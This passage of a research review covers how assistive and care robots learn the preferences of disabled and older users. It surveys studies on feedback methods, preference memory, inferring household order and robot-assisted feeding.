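Shankar and colleagues put those 153 comparisons to people who might use such a robot. Their ten participants, aged 45 on average, had paralysis from causes such as spinal cord injury, stroke or ALS. On a standard scale of independence, they averaged 48 out of 91 on the physical part and had nearly full marks on the cognitive part. They watched videos of the robot fetching things in a kitchen and gave their preferences for how fast it moved, how often it announced what it was doing, and how far away it stayed. Everyone used three methods, in varying order.

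| Method | What participants did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Pairwise comparison | Chose between two configurations, over and over | Stopped at 30 min, after about 41 of 153 |
| Spoken or typed feedback | Watched the task in stages and said what they thought | 6 min 16 s |

The researchers had set the 30-minute limit in advance to prevent extreme fatigue. At the participants' pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. The 41 they completed were close to the minimum needed to build any model of this kind.

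Participants then rated how demanding each method was. They found giving feedback in their own words less demanding than the comparisons on every part of the scale. Free feedback also scored better than the questionnaire on mental and physical demand, but slightly worse on effort and frustration. The researchers attributed the worse scores to one participant who had just done the comparisons and was exhausted, and the difference reversed when they left that person out. Because one person could reverse the result, the safest reading is that free feedback and the questionnaire were about equally easy.

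The study put pairwise comparison at a disadvantage by having participants judge every pair instead of a few well-chosen ones. Shankar and colleagues say that active methods, which choose the pairs to ask about, would still be too demanding for people with severe impairments, but they didn't test one. Ten questions at the same pace would have taken a little over seven minutes, about as long as the spoken feedback.

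The researchers' better argument against the questionnaire, which was the fastest method, is that someone has to write a new form for every new task or setting, whereas a person can talk about anything that bothers her. In this study, however, a remark could change only the three settings, so the system could not have used a complaint about, say, the choice of plate.

### From a remark to a rule

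Participants gave between 4 and 226 words of feedback. A typical remark might be "that scared me, it's too fast!" The person might want a slower robot because she needs more time to move her arm out of the way, or because she feels unsafe, and the two reasons call for different behaviour elsewhere in the task. Simply slowing the robot down whenever it approaches would not account for this difference. In early trials, turning remarks directly into rules produced serious logical errors.

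The researchers therefore added a step from occupational therapy, where therapists interview people to find the reasons behind their habits. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the person's background from an intake interview, their feedback, and a description of each stage of the task. For each stage, it first sorts the facts into occupational therapy's standard categories, such as the person's body and values, their surroundings, and their routines. It then writes a default for each setting, any exceptions, and the reason for them. For someone who has had a stroke and dislikes the robot entering their personal space, it might write that the robot should normally keep a medium distance, but a large one when it approaches from the side.

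Next, the model converts these statements into decision trees, one for each setting. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an instruction. Here the question would be "Is the robot approaching the user's side?", and "yes" would lead to a large distance and "no" to a medium one. The robot's ordinary control software then carries out the instruction within its own safety limits.

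Language models can give a different output each time, so the system produces ten complete sets of trees. A second model, GPT-5.1, scores them on whether each question tests one observable thing, whether the branches are distinct, and whether every path ends in a permitted setting. The system uses the best set, or calls for a human if none is perfect. When the researchers deliberately damaged 360 sets of trees, the second model scored about 97% of the damage correctly. But it checks only the form of the trees, so it would give full marks to a well-formed tree that brings the robot much too close.

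Two experts checked the content by tracing all 42 of the model's statements into the trees, and found that none were missing. Three occupational therapists, with an average of six years' experience, rated the reasoning and the final trees for each participant. They judged that the trees matched what people had asked for and posed no physical or practical risk. On a five-point scale, their ratings were within one point of each other for 93% of the items on reasoning and 90% of those on the trees. These percentages measure how closely the therapists agreed, not how highly they rated the system. The participants also reviewed the settings based on their own feedback, thought them appropriate, and said they would be willing to use the robot.

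The therapists complained that the model sometimes put facts in the wrong category and didn't make fewer announcements as a person got used to the robot. They also wanted it to adjust settings based on a diagnosis, before the person had said anything. That could provide a sensible first guess as long as the person's own remarks override it, since two people with the same spinal injury may want quite different things from a robot.

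Another weakness, which the therapists did not raise, is that the decision tree stores only questions and settings, not the reason the model writes down for each preference. A robot that consults only the tree is like the caregiver whose notes include "left side of bed" but not the rail. Storing the reasons alongside the tree would be an easy improvement.

The study did not make the most important comparison, which is whether the behaviour learned from spoken feedback suited people better than the behaviour learned from the four-minute questionnaire. Shankar and colleagues explain that participants never finished the pairwise comparisons and that the methods produce different kinds of rules, but they could still have shown people videos of the two behaviours and asked which they liked better.

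The robot in the study never came near anyone. The researchers left out feeding and handing objects over, and they cite evidence that people judge simple robot tasks on video much as they do in person. Video is also safer. A robot has to show a person some bad options to learn what she rejects, and Merker and colleagues kept their comparisons in simulation because a real arm making arbitrary movements could hurt someone. But a person watching a screen can't be sure how she would feel with the same arm beside her face. Everyone in the study could also speak or type, so it leaves out some of the people who most need a robot's help.

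### Options that look different and get better

Comparisons may still be the better method for preferences that people can't easily put into words, such as the path an arm takes as it hands over a cup. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, tried to make this kind of teaching less frustrating. They noticed that choosing questions by information gain favours options that tie under the robot's current estimate of the person's preferences, because her answer then breaks the tie. Once the estimate is nearly right, the tied options are mostly mediocre. The person therefore sees no improvement, even though the robot keeps learning, and may conclude that it is ignoring her.

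A method called CMA-ES has the opposite problem. The robot produces variations around its current best guess, asks the person to rank them, and moves its guess towards the ones she ranked highest. The options improve with each round, but they look so similar that people struggle to rank them. With the new method, CMA-ES-IG, the robot produces many variations in the same way, groups similar movements together, and shows the person one from the middle of each group.

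In simulations with 100 artificial users and 30 rounds of ranking, CMA-ES-IG offered better options on average than either of the other methods. Its final estimates of the users' true weights were less accurate than information gain's with four or eight features, but the most accurate with larger numbers of features. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG chose its options in about 5 milliseconds, while information gain took more than six seconds, a noticeable wait before every question.

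Dennler and colleagues then had 14 people, aged 19 to 32, use all three methods. The participants ranked three options at a time to teach a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and to teach a small tabletop robot to express emotions through gestures.

| Method | Robot adapted to me (0–8) | Easy to use (0–8) | Overall rank (0–2, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
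| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

CMA-ES-IG and information gain did not differ significantly in ease of use, so participants seem to have preferred CMA-ES-IG mainly because they could see the robot improving. Visible improvement matters for a care recipient, who might otherwise give up before the robot has learned anything useful.

The participants were university students, and the researchers call for tests with people who have motor impairments. These users would need a different interface, since this one had people drag boxes into order on a screen. They would also need patience, because people spent nearly half a minute watching three nine-second handovers before they ranked them.

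Another drawback is that people can't interpret what the robot has learned. A neural network produced the four features of a handover by compressing 1,000 sample movements, and none of them corresponds to a familiar quantity such as height or speed. A caregiver could spot a mistake in one of Shankar and colleagues' decision trees, but not in a set of four unnamed weights.

### "Help me with the laundry"

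A request can also leave open which task the person wants done. Someone standing at a washing machine who says "help me with the laundry" might want the robot to fetch the detergent, pick up a sock, or take a shirt down from the top of the dryer. The most useful choice depends on what she finds difficult. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a system that works this out by comparing what a person does for herself with what she asks the robot to do.

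A vision-language model processes the robot's camera image every 2.5 seconds and records what the person is doing. A more capable model rates each task she does herself or hands to the robot as low, medium or high on 15 demands, including reaching overhead, bending down, grip strength and memory. A simple statistical model then learns which demands distinguish the tasks she hands over from the ones she does herself. If she carries light things but asks the robot to carry heavy ones, the statistical model will learn that she wants help with heavy lifting. It uses only the past seven days of data, so it can adapt if her health changes.

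When the user makes a vague request, the system lists up to ten tasks the robot could do. It scores each task on how relevant it is to the scene and the user's recent activities, and on how closely it resembles the tasks she usually hands over, then multiplies the two scores. A task with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.27, so it ranks below one with 0.6 and 0.8, which gets 0.48. The robot then asks whether she wants help with the highest-ranked tasks, and can add a reason, such as saving her from lifting something heavy, but she makes the final choice.

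Aliasghari and Nejat tested this with videos of three made-up histories, in which the user asked for help with reaching high, bending down or lifting heavy things. They ran each history ten times, always ending with the same request about the laundry. At least one of the top two suggestions suited both the laundry and the user's difficulty in 9 of the 10 reaching trials and in all of the bending and lifting trials. When they removed the score based on the user's past requests, neither suggestion addressed the difficulty in 7 of the 10 reaching trials and 6 of the 10 lifting trials. The personal history therefore improved the suggestions, at least when the pattern in it was this clear.

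The suggestions took about a minute, long enough that many people would have picked up the sock themselves. When the models reasoned less, the wait fell to between 20 and 24 seconds, but the number of successes also fell, to 8, 10 and 7.

Real histories will be messier, and the researchers have not yet run a study with users. The system would not distinguish someone who bends down in pain because she hates asking for help from someone who bends without trouble. The robot also has to watch and listen for days to learn anything, which some people will refuse in a bedroom or bathroom. The robot might learn as much without a camera from a short conversation about what the person finds hard, like one an occupational therapist would have.

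### Changing the record

PARAssist discards evidence after a week, whether or not it still holds. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026), the robot instead keeps a preference until the person contradicts it. In the paper's example, the robot has no record on the first day of what a user called Kate likes to drink, so it asks and stores her answer, Coke. On the second day it brings her Coke, but Kate is sleepy and tells it that she prefers tea when she feels that way. By the third day she has switched to coffee, so she corrects the robot again when it brings tea.

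The memory consists of short written notes, kept separately for each user. Before acting, the system looks up the relevant notes and asks a question if they don't show what the person wants. If the person comments afterwards, the system uses a language model to check whether the comment contains a preference or is just a "thank you". If it contains a preference, the system finds the most similar existing note. It rewrites that note if the preference is similar enough, and otherwise adds a new one.

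To test this, the researchers created 40 artificial users, each simulated by a language model, who asked for things to be fetched or put away in homes and offices. They gave these users unusual preferences, so that common sense would not be enough to predict them. The system first learned each user's preferences, then took a test without any help. The users' preferences then changed, and the system learned and was tested again. The table shows the share of tasks it got right in each test.

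| Version of the system | Before preferences changed | After they changed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Asks before acting, takes no corrections | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Takes corrections, never asks first | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

The version that only asked beforehand ended up doing worse than a version with no memory. Once it had a note that a user liked Coke, the request no longer seemed unclear, so it stopped asking and kept bringing Coke even after the user's preference changed. But in a second test, on online shopping, the same version did much better than no memory after preferences changed (56% against 27%). Corrections helped in both tests.

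Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using both questions and corrections. A robot that learns from its first mistake after a person changes her mind will make about one mistake per change. Without corrections, its mistakes keep growing with the number of tasks. Questions deal with requests that are unclear from the start. If each question has m answers that divide the possibilities evenly, k questions cut the chance of error to at most 1 in m^k. For example, two questions with four answers each cut it to at most 1 in 16. The argument assumes that people answer accurately and that one correction per change is enough.

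Asking first added little to the final scores, since corrections had taught the system most of the same things by then. It mainly prevented early mistakes. This is a modest gain for a robot that fetches drinks, because a wrong drink is easy to replace. It matters much more for a robot that washes people, because the robot's first mistake might be to touch someone where she can't bear to be touched.

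The best version still got about three tasks in ten wrong. It ran on GPT-4o, and the much stronger models of late 2026 would probably do better. Even those models could not account for Kate's switch to coffee without some information about it.

Rewriting notes can erase true information. If a woman turns down a walk in January, for example, the robot might replace "likes going outdoors" with "prefers to stay in". The note has to include the condition, as with Kate's tea, and keeping the old version would also help.

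The method also relies on people to complain. The artificial users told the system what was wrong whenever it made a mistake, but some of the nursing home residents whom Block, Madrigal and Roberts interviewed preferred to leave things to the staff. If such a resident accepted the wrong drink without comment, the robot would not change its note and would bring the same drink the next day.

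## Belongings: inferring a person's order from their home

A robot may still learn a lot from the home of someone who accepts the wrong drink without comment, because most of her belongings are already where she or somebody else put them. If there are mugs by the kettle, the robot can put the next clean mug beside them without asking. Care workers who clean and put things away in other people's homes rely on the same clues, and know that a stranger can easily misread them.

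### Other people's things

*Care of the Home and Personal Belongings*, from Milne Publishing, teaches aides early in their training that housekeeping in a patient's home differs from housekeeping in their own. In *Where are my things?*, a post on a care company's blog, a live-in carer makes it a rule not to rearrange a client's kitchen or living room, even if another layout might suit the carer better, because clients can become angry and anxious when a stranger has moved their things. One blog post is weak evidence, but researchers who followed care workers into homes saw similar trouble.

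*Supporting independence at home for people living with dementia* (Leverton, Burton and colleagues, 2021) draws on 100 hours of observing 16 English homecare workers with 17 clients. It concludes that workers should respect the home "as an extension of self". One client, Betty, had to sleep downstairs because her cousin thought it safer. When her care worker Angela reminded her of this, Betty half-jokingly compared it to locking a dog out of its room.

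A woman in Reykjavik resisted a similar change, according to *Complicated Interactions in Home Care* (Einarsdottir, Snorradottir and colleagues, 2026). She slept on her living-room couch because she could no longer use her upstairs bedroom. Nurses had to bend over the couch every day to dress a bad wound, and she was at risk of bedsores, but she refused a special mattress and any other new equipment. She had beautiful furniture and a piano she used to play, and she wasn't willing to turn her home into a hospital.

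Some homes have to change before care can start. The same researchers heard about a man with a brain injury whose flat was so full of junk that a care worker couldn't move around in it, and there were flies in the fridge. A special team cleaned it first. In homes like this, staff had to agree on the cleaning with the client or a relative and get permission to do it. *Home care for patients with dirty homes* recommends that every home care organisation have a step-by-step plan, with criteria for giving and refusing care. One suggested criterion is whether the nurse can do the job as intended. This test is useful because a home can look messy to most visitors and still pass.

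Even a small act of help can leave a person unsure about her own things. *Problems identified by dual sensory impaired older adults in long-term care* collected difficulties reported by residents who had lost both sight and hearing. Twenty-six of these difficulties concerned control over their belongings, and another 18 concerned how nurses handled those belongings or medicines. One resident said a nurse had put something in her fridge and quickly left, and she wasn't sure who the nurse was or what the nurse had done.

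People who move into a care home often lose control of their possessions before they arrive. In *Experiences of members of the care triad on transitioning from home*, a resident describes how his family gave away the tablet that held all his memories without asking him. They also told him his pictures wouldn't fit in the room, though he thought they would. *Care Home Life and Identity* describes Julia, a former seamstress whose sewing machine reminded her of her late husband but went into storage because it was too large. Lee (2019), who observed daily life in care homes for a doctoral thesis, found that people with dementia had no part in decisions about their possessions.

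In these studies, good workers learn what to leave alone through their relationship with the person more than through a method. Staff in *Creating conditions for a sense of security during the evenings and nights* took guidance from older people and acted as their "hands and feet". In *You can't just put somebody in a situation with no armour*, which draws on the same fieldwork as Leverton and colleagues, a client's wife says that she, her husband and a new care worker "learned what to do together". Angela said that she and Betty worked "like each other's brains". Betty's family later dismissed Angela, after more than two years, for becoming too involved in the home. Her replacement would have found everything in its usual place without knowing, as Angela did, why it was there. A newly delivered robot would also lack that knowledge.

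### Two rules for five objects

Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to get robots to work out the rest of a person's order from examples. In 2015, Nichola Abdo and colleagues used collaborative filtering, a technique also used to recommend films, to predict how one person would organise shelves from how other people had organised theirs. If you keep flour with sugar, and most people who do so also keep rice with pasta, the robot predicts that you will too. In 2021, Ivan Kapelyukh and Edward Johns trained a neural network to learn a person's "tidying style" from scenes that person had arranged. The network stores the style as a list of numbers, so people can't tell from it why the robot chose a shelf.

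TidyBot, a 2023 system, gives a language model a few examples of where a person puts things, and the model summarises them as a rule in ordinary words. The robot then applies the rule to new objects. A person can read and correct the rule, but a rule that looks sensible can still be wrong.

Suppose a woman has put away the first five objects in this table, and the robot now has to put away the sixth.

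| Object | Where she keeps it | What it is for | How often she uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Counter | Drinks | Daily |
| Tea tin | Counter | Drinks | Daily |
| Coffee jar | Counter | Drinks | Daily |
| Cake tin | High cupboard | Baking | Rarely |
| Muffin tray | High cupboard | Baking | Rarely |
| Small baking dish | ? | Baking | Daily |

The robot might infer that things for drinks go on the counter and things for baking go in the high cupboard, so it would put the baking dish in the cupboard. But she might instead keep whatever she uses daily within reach and put the rest up high, which would leave the dish on the counter. Both rules fit all five objects. If she heats her dinner in the dish every night and can't reach the cupboard, a robot that follows the first rule will put the dish where she can't get it.

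Both rules predict the five placements perfectly, so if the robot starts by giving each rule a 50% chance, Bayes' theorem leaves them at 50%. Twenty more mugs and muffin trays wouldn't change that. The robot can tell the rules apart only with an object for which they predict different places, so it should ask about the baking dish or watch where she puts it.

If the robot does neither, its choice depends on which rule it initially rated as more likely. A language model's starting assumptions come largely from text about how people in general organise kitchens. A system like TidyBot can therefore learn from one woman's examples and still apply a common preference where hers is unusual.

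### Four reasons for putting something somewhere

The two rules correspond to two of the four reasons that Fashae and colleagues proposed for where people put things: keeping related things together and keeping frequently used things easy to reach. The other two are choosing a spot that suits the room's layout and choosing the place where other people would expect to find the object.

In each pictured room, participants arranged objects from scratch and rearranged an existing layout. They also rated twelve statements, three for each of the four reasons. Their ratings fell roughly into the four expected groups, which accounted for 61% of the variation.

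Participants who reported following any of the first three reasons more strongly tended to be more satisfied with the result. For example, a rise of one standard deviation in the ratings for suiting the layout was associated with three times the odds of higher satisfaction. The link between satisfaction and following other people's expectations was weaker and could have been due to chance. Few participants mentioned such expectations when they explained their choices in their own words, and those who did usually gave another reason too. Fashae and colleagues suggest that common sense rules out unsafe or unhygienic places, and that people choose among the rest for other reasons. That may describe these participants well, but any such rule would have to allow a wheelchair user to keep mugs on a kitchen chair.

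The researchers then built a planner that searches for the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of scores on the four reasons. The weights come from the person's questionnaire. They tested the planner on four participants with ten objects each, and counted how many objects it put where the participant had.

| Participant's strongest reason | Room | Objects in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping related things together | Kitchen | 9 of 10 |
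| Easy reach for frequent use | Kitchen | 8 of 10 |
| Suiting the layout | Living room | 6 of 10 |
| None, all four equal | Living room | 4 of 10 |

The planner made some odd mistakes. It put crackers in the fridge and, in both living rooms, put a throw pillow in a decorative bowl.

How good these scores are depends on how often people agree anyway. The overlap between participants that Fashae and colleagues report implies that two people would put roughly five of ten objects in the same place in the kitchen, and between three and four in the living room. The planner did much better than copying a random participant in the kitchens, but hardly better in the last living room. It also used information about where participants had put things in an earlier task, so the personal weights may explain only part of its performance. Running the planner with another person's weights would show how much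 they contribute, but the paper reports no such test.

The planner has another weakness for disabled users because it uses where participants put things, rather than how far the user can reach, to estimate how accessible each cupboard is. One participant wanted the spices in a drawer because of their height, and a robot needs to know such things to judge what is convenient.

Convention is an even poorer guide to what is behind a cupboard door. In *Break Out the Silverware*, Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman (2025) collected 100 examples of where people kept items such as bottle openers, painkillers and screwdrivers, from 74 participants' kitchens. Each kitchen photograph showed about 19 drawers and cupboards, so a random guess would be right about 5% of the time. People looking at the photographs were right about 30% of the time, so shared expectations clearly help but are usually wrong.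 A better AI model might beat the human guessers, but a photograph of closed doors may not contain the answer.

### When the arrangement is not a preference

Learning from a person's home only helps if the home is the way they want it. In *Understanding how users of home-based aged care services with cognitive impairment*, 23 of 24 people were content with how clean and comfortable their homes were. The other was embarrassed by her kitchen, which she called "absolutely disgusting". She had a bad back, and her helpers couldn't come often enough to keep the kitchen clean. A robot that learned her preferences from that kitchen would keep it in a state she was ashamed of.

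*The experiences of older individuals providing care to older dependents*, a study in Spain, describes an older carer who keeps everything in her dining-room dresser. She remembers the house as "more organized" before she had someone to care for, but if she puts her bag away she can't find her money or keys, and if she puts the adult diapers away her daughters can't find them. A robot that cleared the dresser would make her day harder, even though she hasn't come to like clutter.

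Both women live with disorder they didn't choose, but one wants it gone and the other needs it left alone for now. A robot couldn't learn this from photographs of the two rooms, because it would have to know about the bad back and the daughters. It also shouldn't treat the current arrangement of the Spanish carer's dresser as a permanent rule, because she may want her old order back when her caring duties end.

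Disability can also make a home unusually orderly. A participant in *Assistive technology use in domestic activities by people who are blind* said that losing their sight had made them tidier, and that they found cleaning therapeutic. Another needed to label cleaning supplies and store them carefully, because it was easy to forget where they kept things they didn't use every day. For people like this, an object's exact position can matter far more than how the room looks. *Effect of nursing guidelines on first-year nursing students' knowledge and reported practice* covers practices for older people with poor sight, including keeping things in fixed places and telling the person about any change. A robot that moved a bottle ten centimetres to straighten a row would go against the first practice, and also the second if it didn't tell the person.

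Someone else may have arranged the things in a person's home. Leverton and colleagues saw a bike blocking the hallway of Beatrice, a 96-year-old with dementia. One of her care workers had left it there while on holiday, although Beatrice had asked for it to be taken away. A robot that learned from the hallway would infer that bikes belong there, and might put the bike back after someone moved it. A care home room is even less reliable evidence, since relatives or staff may have chosen what is in it. In *Experiences and needs of residents with dementia in relocating*, family, staff or movers packed everything, and residents found their belongings already in place when they arrived. Most found this comforting, but they might not have chosen the same arrangement themselves.

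Habit is harder to classify. Someone may have kept plates in an awkward cupboard for forty years only because they ended up there on moving day, and might welcome a better place. But a familiar arrangement can be worth protecting even if nobody chose it. Brian, another of the clients with dementia, had moved to a more accessible home with rails in the bathroom. He found the new bathroom claustrophobic, and his wife and care workers often had trouble getting him into it.

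A robot could weigh this evidence better if it recorded who put each object where, and when. If a woman moves her mug back after a visitor has tidied it away, that is much stronger evidence of where she wants it than the mug staying in one place for a month. Knowing who moved an object also matters in a shared home, even before anyone decides whose wishes should prevail. But someone who can't move things can't put the mug back, so the robot must rely more on asking her.

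### Leaving things where they are

A robot that can't tell why an object is where it is could leave it there. Most tidying systems don't have this option because they assume every object they receive needs a place. Collin and Ayub (2026) added this option to a system called APOLLO in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*.

APOLLO trains a small model for one person in one room, using five earlier arrangements. For each object, the model assigns a probability to every available surface and to the option "unplaced". If the two highest probabilities are close, the system also consults a language model about the object. In the main test, "close" meant less than five percentage points apart, such as 41% for the shelf and 39% for "unplaced".

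Collin and Ayub had a language model create 30 artificial users with ten styles of organising and fill 150 rooms to match. One style groups things strictly by category and another keeps everything within low reach, much as in the two rules for the baking dish. An "exclusionist" style leaves most things out of the arrangement.

| System | Correct surface, for objects that had one | Correctly left unplaced | Correct overall |
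|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 30% | 22% | 25% |
| Small personal model alone | 17% | 56% | 38% |
| APOLLO (both) | 25% | 47% | 39% |

The language model was the best at finding a surface but usually moved things it should have left alone. The small model was worse at finding a surface but usually left alone the things it should have. That second result is not very impressive, because a robot that never moved anything would score 100% on the same measure. Combining the two barely improved the overall result, and APOLLO still found a place for about half the objects that should have stayed out.

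On an older benchmark of single pieces of furniture, where every object has a place, APOLLO scored 61% and the language model alone 59%. A version of TidyBot scored 44%, but it learned its rule from only one earlier arrangement. Both tests used language models well behind those of late 2026, so newer ones would probably score higher.

The artificial users are a more serious limitation, since no human confirmed that their choices resembled real preferences. The researchers also discarded 60% of the objects that the language model had chosen to leave out, to stop a few styles from dominating. With two of ten visible objects already in the wrong place when the robot arrived, APOLLO's overall score fell only from 35.9% to 35.4%. But the five earlier arrangements it learned from were still correct, so the test covers recent misplacements, such as a mug left on the sofa yesterday, but not a kitchen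 where things have been in the wrong place for months.

"Unplaced" also means that an object has no place in the person's arrangement, not that the robot is unsure where it goes. When APOLLO is unsure, it queries the language model and acts on the answer. In a real home, it would often be better to leave the object where it is or ask the owner.

A simple calculation shows how sure a robot should be before it moves something. Suppose that putting an object in the right place is worth 1 point to the owner, and putting it in the wrong place costs her 4. If the robot is right with probability p, its average gain is

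p − 4 × (1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is more than 80%. For a blind owner who would have to search the whole kitchen, a mistake might cost 19 points, and the robot would then need to be more than 95% sure. The points are invented, but any sensible values would make the robot more cautious in some homes than in others. Throwing something out can cost far more than a misplaced mug, so the robot should get permission first, as the Reykjavik staff did.

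### Teaching a robot about one cup

A robot can learn where mugs go without learning which mug belongs to whom. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tackles this by having the owner wear smart glasses that share her view with the robot. The robot asks about particular objects while she uses them.

The system first recognises an object and gives it an identity, such as "Cup 01", so it can recognise the same cup later. It then lists tasks in which the robot might handle the cup, such as fetching water or putting it away. For each task, a language model lists personal information that could change what the robot does. It checks each item by generating two possible answers and working out what the robot would do differently. For example, the question of whether the owner drinks water or coffee from this cup passes the check, because the answer affects which cup the robot should bring.

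The system removes questions whose answers the robot already knows, then scores each of the others from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the owner is doing and from 0 to 2 for later usefulness. It multiplies the two scores and asks the question with the highest result. A question about drinks could score 2 × 2 = 4 while she sips from the cup. A useful question unrelated to what she is doing scores 0 × 2 = 0, so the system saves it for later. The system stores her answer with any restriction she mentions, such as using the cup only for water, and updates the record if she corrects it.

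In a simulated home, 18 people put away three sets of five objects. With one set they decided what to tell the robot, with another the robot questioned them afterwards, and with the third it asked questions as they worked. They rated the burden of each method from 1 to 7, where higher is worse.

| Burden | Person volunteers information | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
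| Keeping track of what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to think back to what they were doing | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

Interruption did not differ significantly across the three methods, and overall workload was about the same. Eleven people preferred questions during the task, five preferred them afterwards, and two preferred to volunteer the information. Some wanted to choose when they were asked, for example by pausing the questions when they were busy.

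The questions also brought up facts that people would not have thought to mention. One participant said it had not occurred to them to explain what different cups were for. Another complained that the robot said it had remembered the answer without saying what it had remembered. If the robot repeated the fact back, the owner could catch a mistake before the robot acted on it.

Hu and colleagues measured how participants felt about the teaching, but did not test whether the robot later brought the right cup. The participants were aged 19 to 33 and had to pretend that the objects were their own, so they could invent an answer where a real owner might hesitate. The method also works best for someone who handles her own belongings. A woman who can't lift a cup would give the system few occasions to ask about it. The robot could ask while holding the cup where she can see it, before putting it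 away. A care worker could also wear the glasses while the woman answers, but that would bring a camera worn by someone else into her home. One participant in the study wanted the recordings processed locally and kept out of the company's databases.

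## Eating with a robot's help: letting the person set the terms

A feeding robot can't put off its decisions for long, because the diner is hungry, whereas a robot that isn't sure where a mug belongs can leave it on the counter. For every bite, the feeding robot has to pick a piece of food, offer it at the right moment and stop the fork in the right place. One man who tried the University of Washington's robot ate 31 bites in under an hour, so even a small mistake about what he likes could have annoyed him at every bite.

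### What varies from one eater to the next

People differ even in how big a bite they want. For *A Community-Centered Design Framework for Robot-Assisted Feeding Systems*, Bhattacharjee, Cabrera and colleagues (2019) watched five care recipients eat together in an assisted-living community, interviewed them and five of their caregivers, and surveyed 15 specialists, including occupational and speech therapists. One care recipient needed small pieces to avoid trouble with chewing and swallowing, while a caregiver had noticed that the man she fed liked his mouth full. Three care recipients said their food had to be cut up, and another liked someone to cut it as he ate.

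Two of the five chose their next bite only some of the time, so they would probably tire of a robot that always asked, and of one that never did. Eight of the specialists brought up pace. One care recipient felt that caregivers sometimes hurried, and hoped a robot would adjust its pace, while another looked forward to a robot being faster.

*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) found similar disagreements among 21 care recipients, two of whom were helping to design the feeding robot. The other 19 watched videos of the robot and discussed them in 90-minute online sessions. One wanted it to move as fast as possible until just before it reached their head. Another had a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe, and had to eat slowly. One wanted the robot to choose the bites when they ate with other people, but another said that pressing a switch and then waiting made them feel they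 had lost control. The researchers sorted the requests into 46 types. Some people also expected their own preferences to change as their energy varied over a day or as a disease progressed.

Diners differ on the fork's angle and on whether it should stop in front of the mouth or go inside. The man who tried the Washington robot at home wanted the fork to approach from below his eyeline, but it came in at eye level no matter what he adjusted.

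### Other people at the table

Eating with other people makes all of this harder. For *Design Principles for Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts*, Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who rely on caregivers to eat. The interviews were led by the man who for a long time let only his mother feed him. One participant enjoyed eating with others, alternating bites with his helper, but most preferred not to eat socially because it had gone badly so often.

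Some of the trouble came from how people helped. One young man felt pressure to chew faster when a caregiver held the next forkful in front of his face. A woman said that instructing her caregiver on details such as how much food to put on the fork took up the whole conversation. Another would have needed four times as long as her friends to eat until she was full, so she ate less and had a second meal at home. She thought nobody fed her as well as her parents, but she couldn't bring them to some events.

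A woman with multiple sclerosis, who later tested a system for timing bites, described caregivers who weren't paying attention. Some picked up the fork while she was still chewing or offered her a bite while she was talking. If the television was on, they watched that instead of her. A robot that can't detect chewing and talking will make the same timing mistakes, even though television doesn't distract it.

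A feeding robot may also take away the conversation that comes with human help. One caregiver in the assisted-living study said that she and her colleagues talk and laugh with the people they feed, but a specialist in the same study said that caregivers can be too busy with the feeding, or too rushed, to talk. If a robot held the fork, the caregiver could sit down and eat too. Several people in the 2023 interviews hoped for this, but none of them used a feeding robot, so they were guessing how it would feel.

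### Choosing a bite by tapping on it

The Washington robot leaves most decisions to the diner. Nanavati and colleagues arrived at this design by listing ways a meal can depart from plan, such as a cough, a half-eaten bite or a plate that has moved. To handle these by prediction, a robot would need to recognise each one, and it would still miss some. Their first co-designer noticed that diners could solve many of these problems themselves if they could stop the robot, repeat a step or steer the arm. The researchers therefore had the diner's app control the sequence of actions, so she can pause, go back or change course at any point.

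To choose a bite, the diner taps the piece she wants in a live picture of the plate on her phone or tablet. An image model draws three possible outlines around that spot, each with a dot showing roughly where the fork will go in. She picks one or taps again. The robot doesn't need to identify the food, which helps it handle unfamiliar dishes. It spears the piece and holds it at a resting position until she sends it to her mouth. If the fork came up empty, she sends it back to the plate.

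Diners can also change the arm's waiting positions above the plate, at rest and in front of the face, and try the new movement immediately. At several stages, the robot waits for a command unless they have set it to continue when its camera detects, for example, that the fork is empty. The 1-newton force limit near the face applies whatever settings they choose.

Six people with motor impairments, including the second co-designer, each ate a meal with the robot in a cafeteria, office or conference room. They rated the robot above their caregivers for control and independence, and five of the six were confident they would remain safe. The robot picked up food on 65% to 88% of its attempts, depending on the diner, and nearly always brought it to where they could eat it. But a typical bite took between one minute and almost two and a half, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.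 Researchers also had to step in at least once during every meal, for example to move the plate or restart the software.

Ratings of how easy the robot was to use ranged from F to A+. The F came from a man whose own way of feeding himself already gave him much of what the robot offered. The researchers had not shown participants how to change the settings or steer the arm by hand, so this study supports letting people choose their bites but can't show whether the other controls help.

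### Ten meals at home

The better evidence on those controls comes from the home of the second co-designer, who has quadriplegia and operates his phone with a mouth joystick. He ate two meals a day with the robot for five days. He spent some days in a wheelchair and others in bed, so the robot, plate and lamps were often in new positions. He began each meal by checking the arm's positions and kept adjusting the resting position until the arm stayed well clear of his computer.

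Lighting sometimes confused the face-detection software. When reflections from his forehead caused false detections, he had a caregiver put a cap on him. When nothing helped, he steered the robot himself because he didn't want it bringing a fork near his eyes on its own. Steering took many separate movements until he had an idea the designers hadn't anticipated. He changed the robot's resting position so that turning a single joint would bring the fork to his mouth, and after that he needed only one button.

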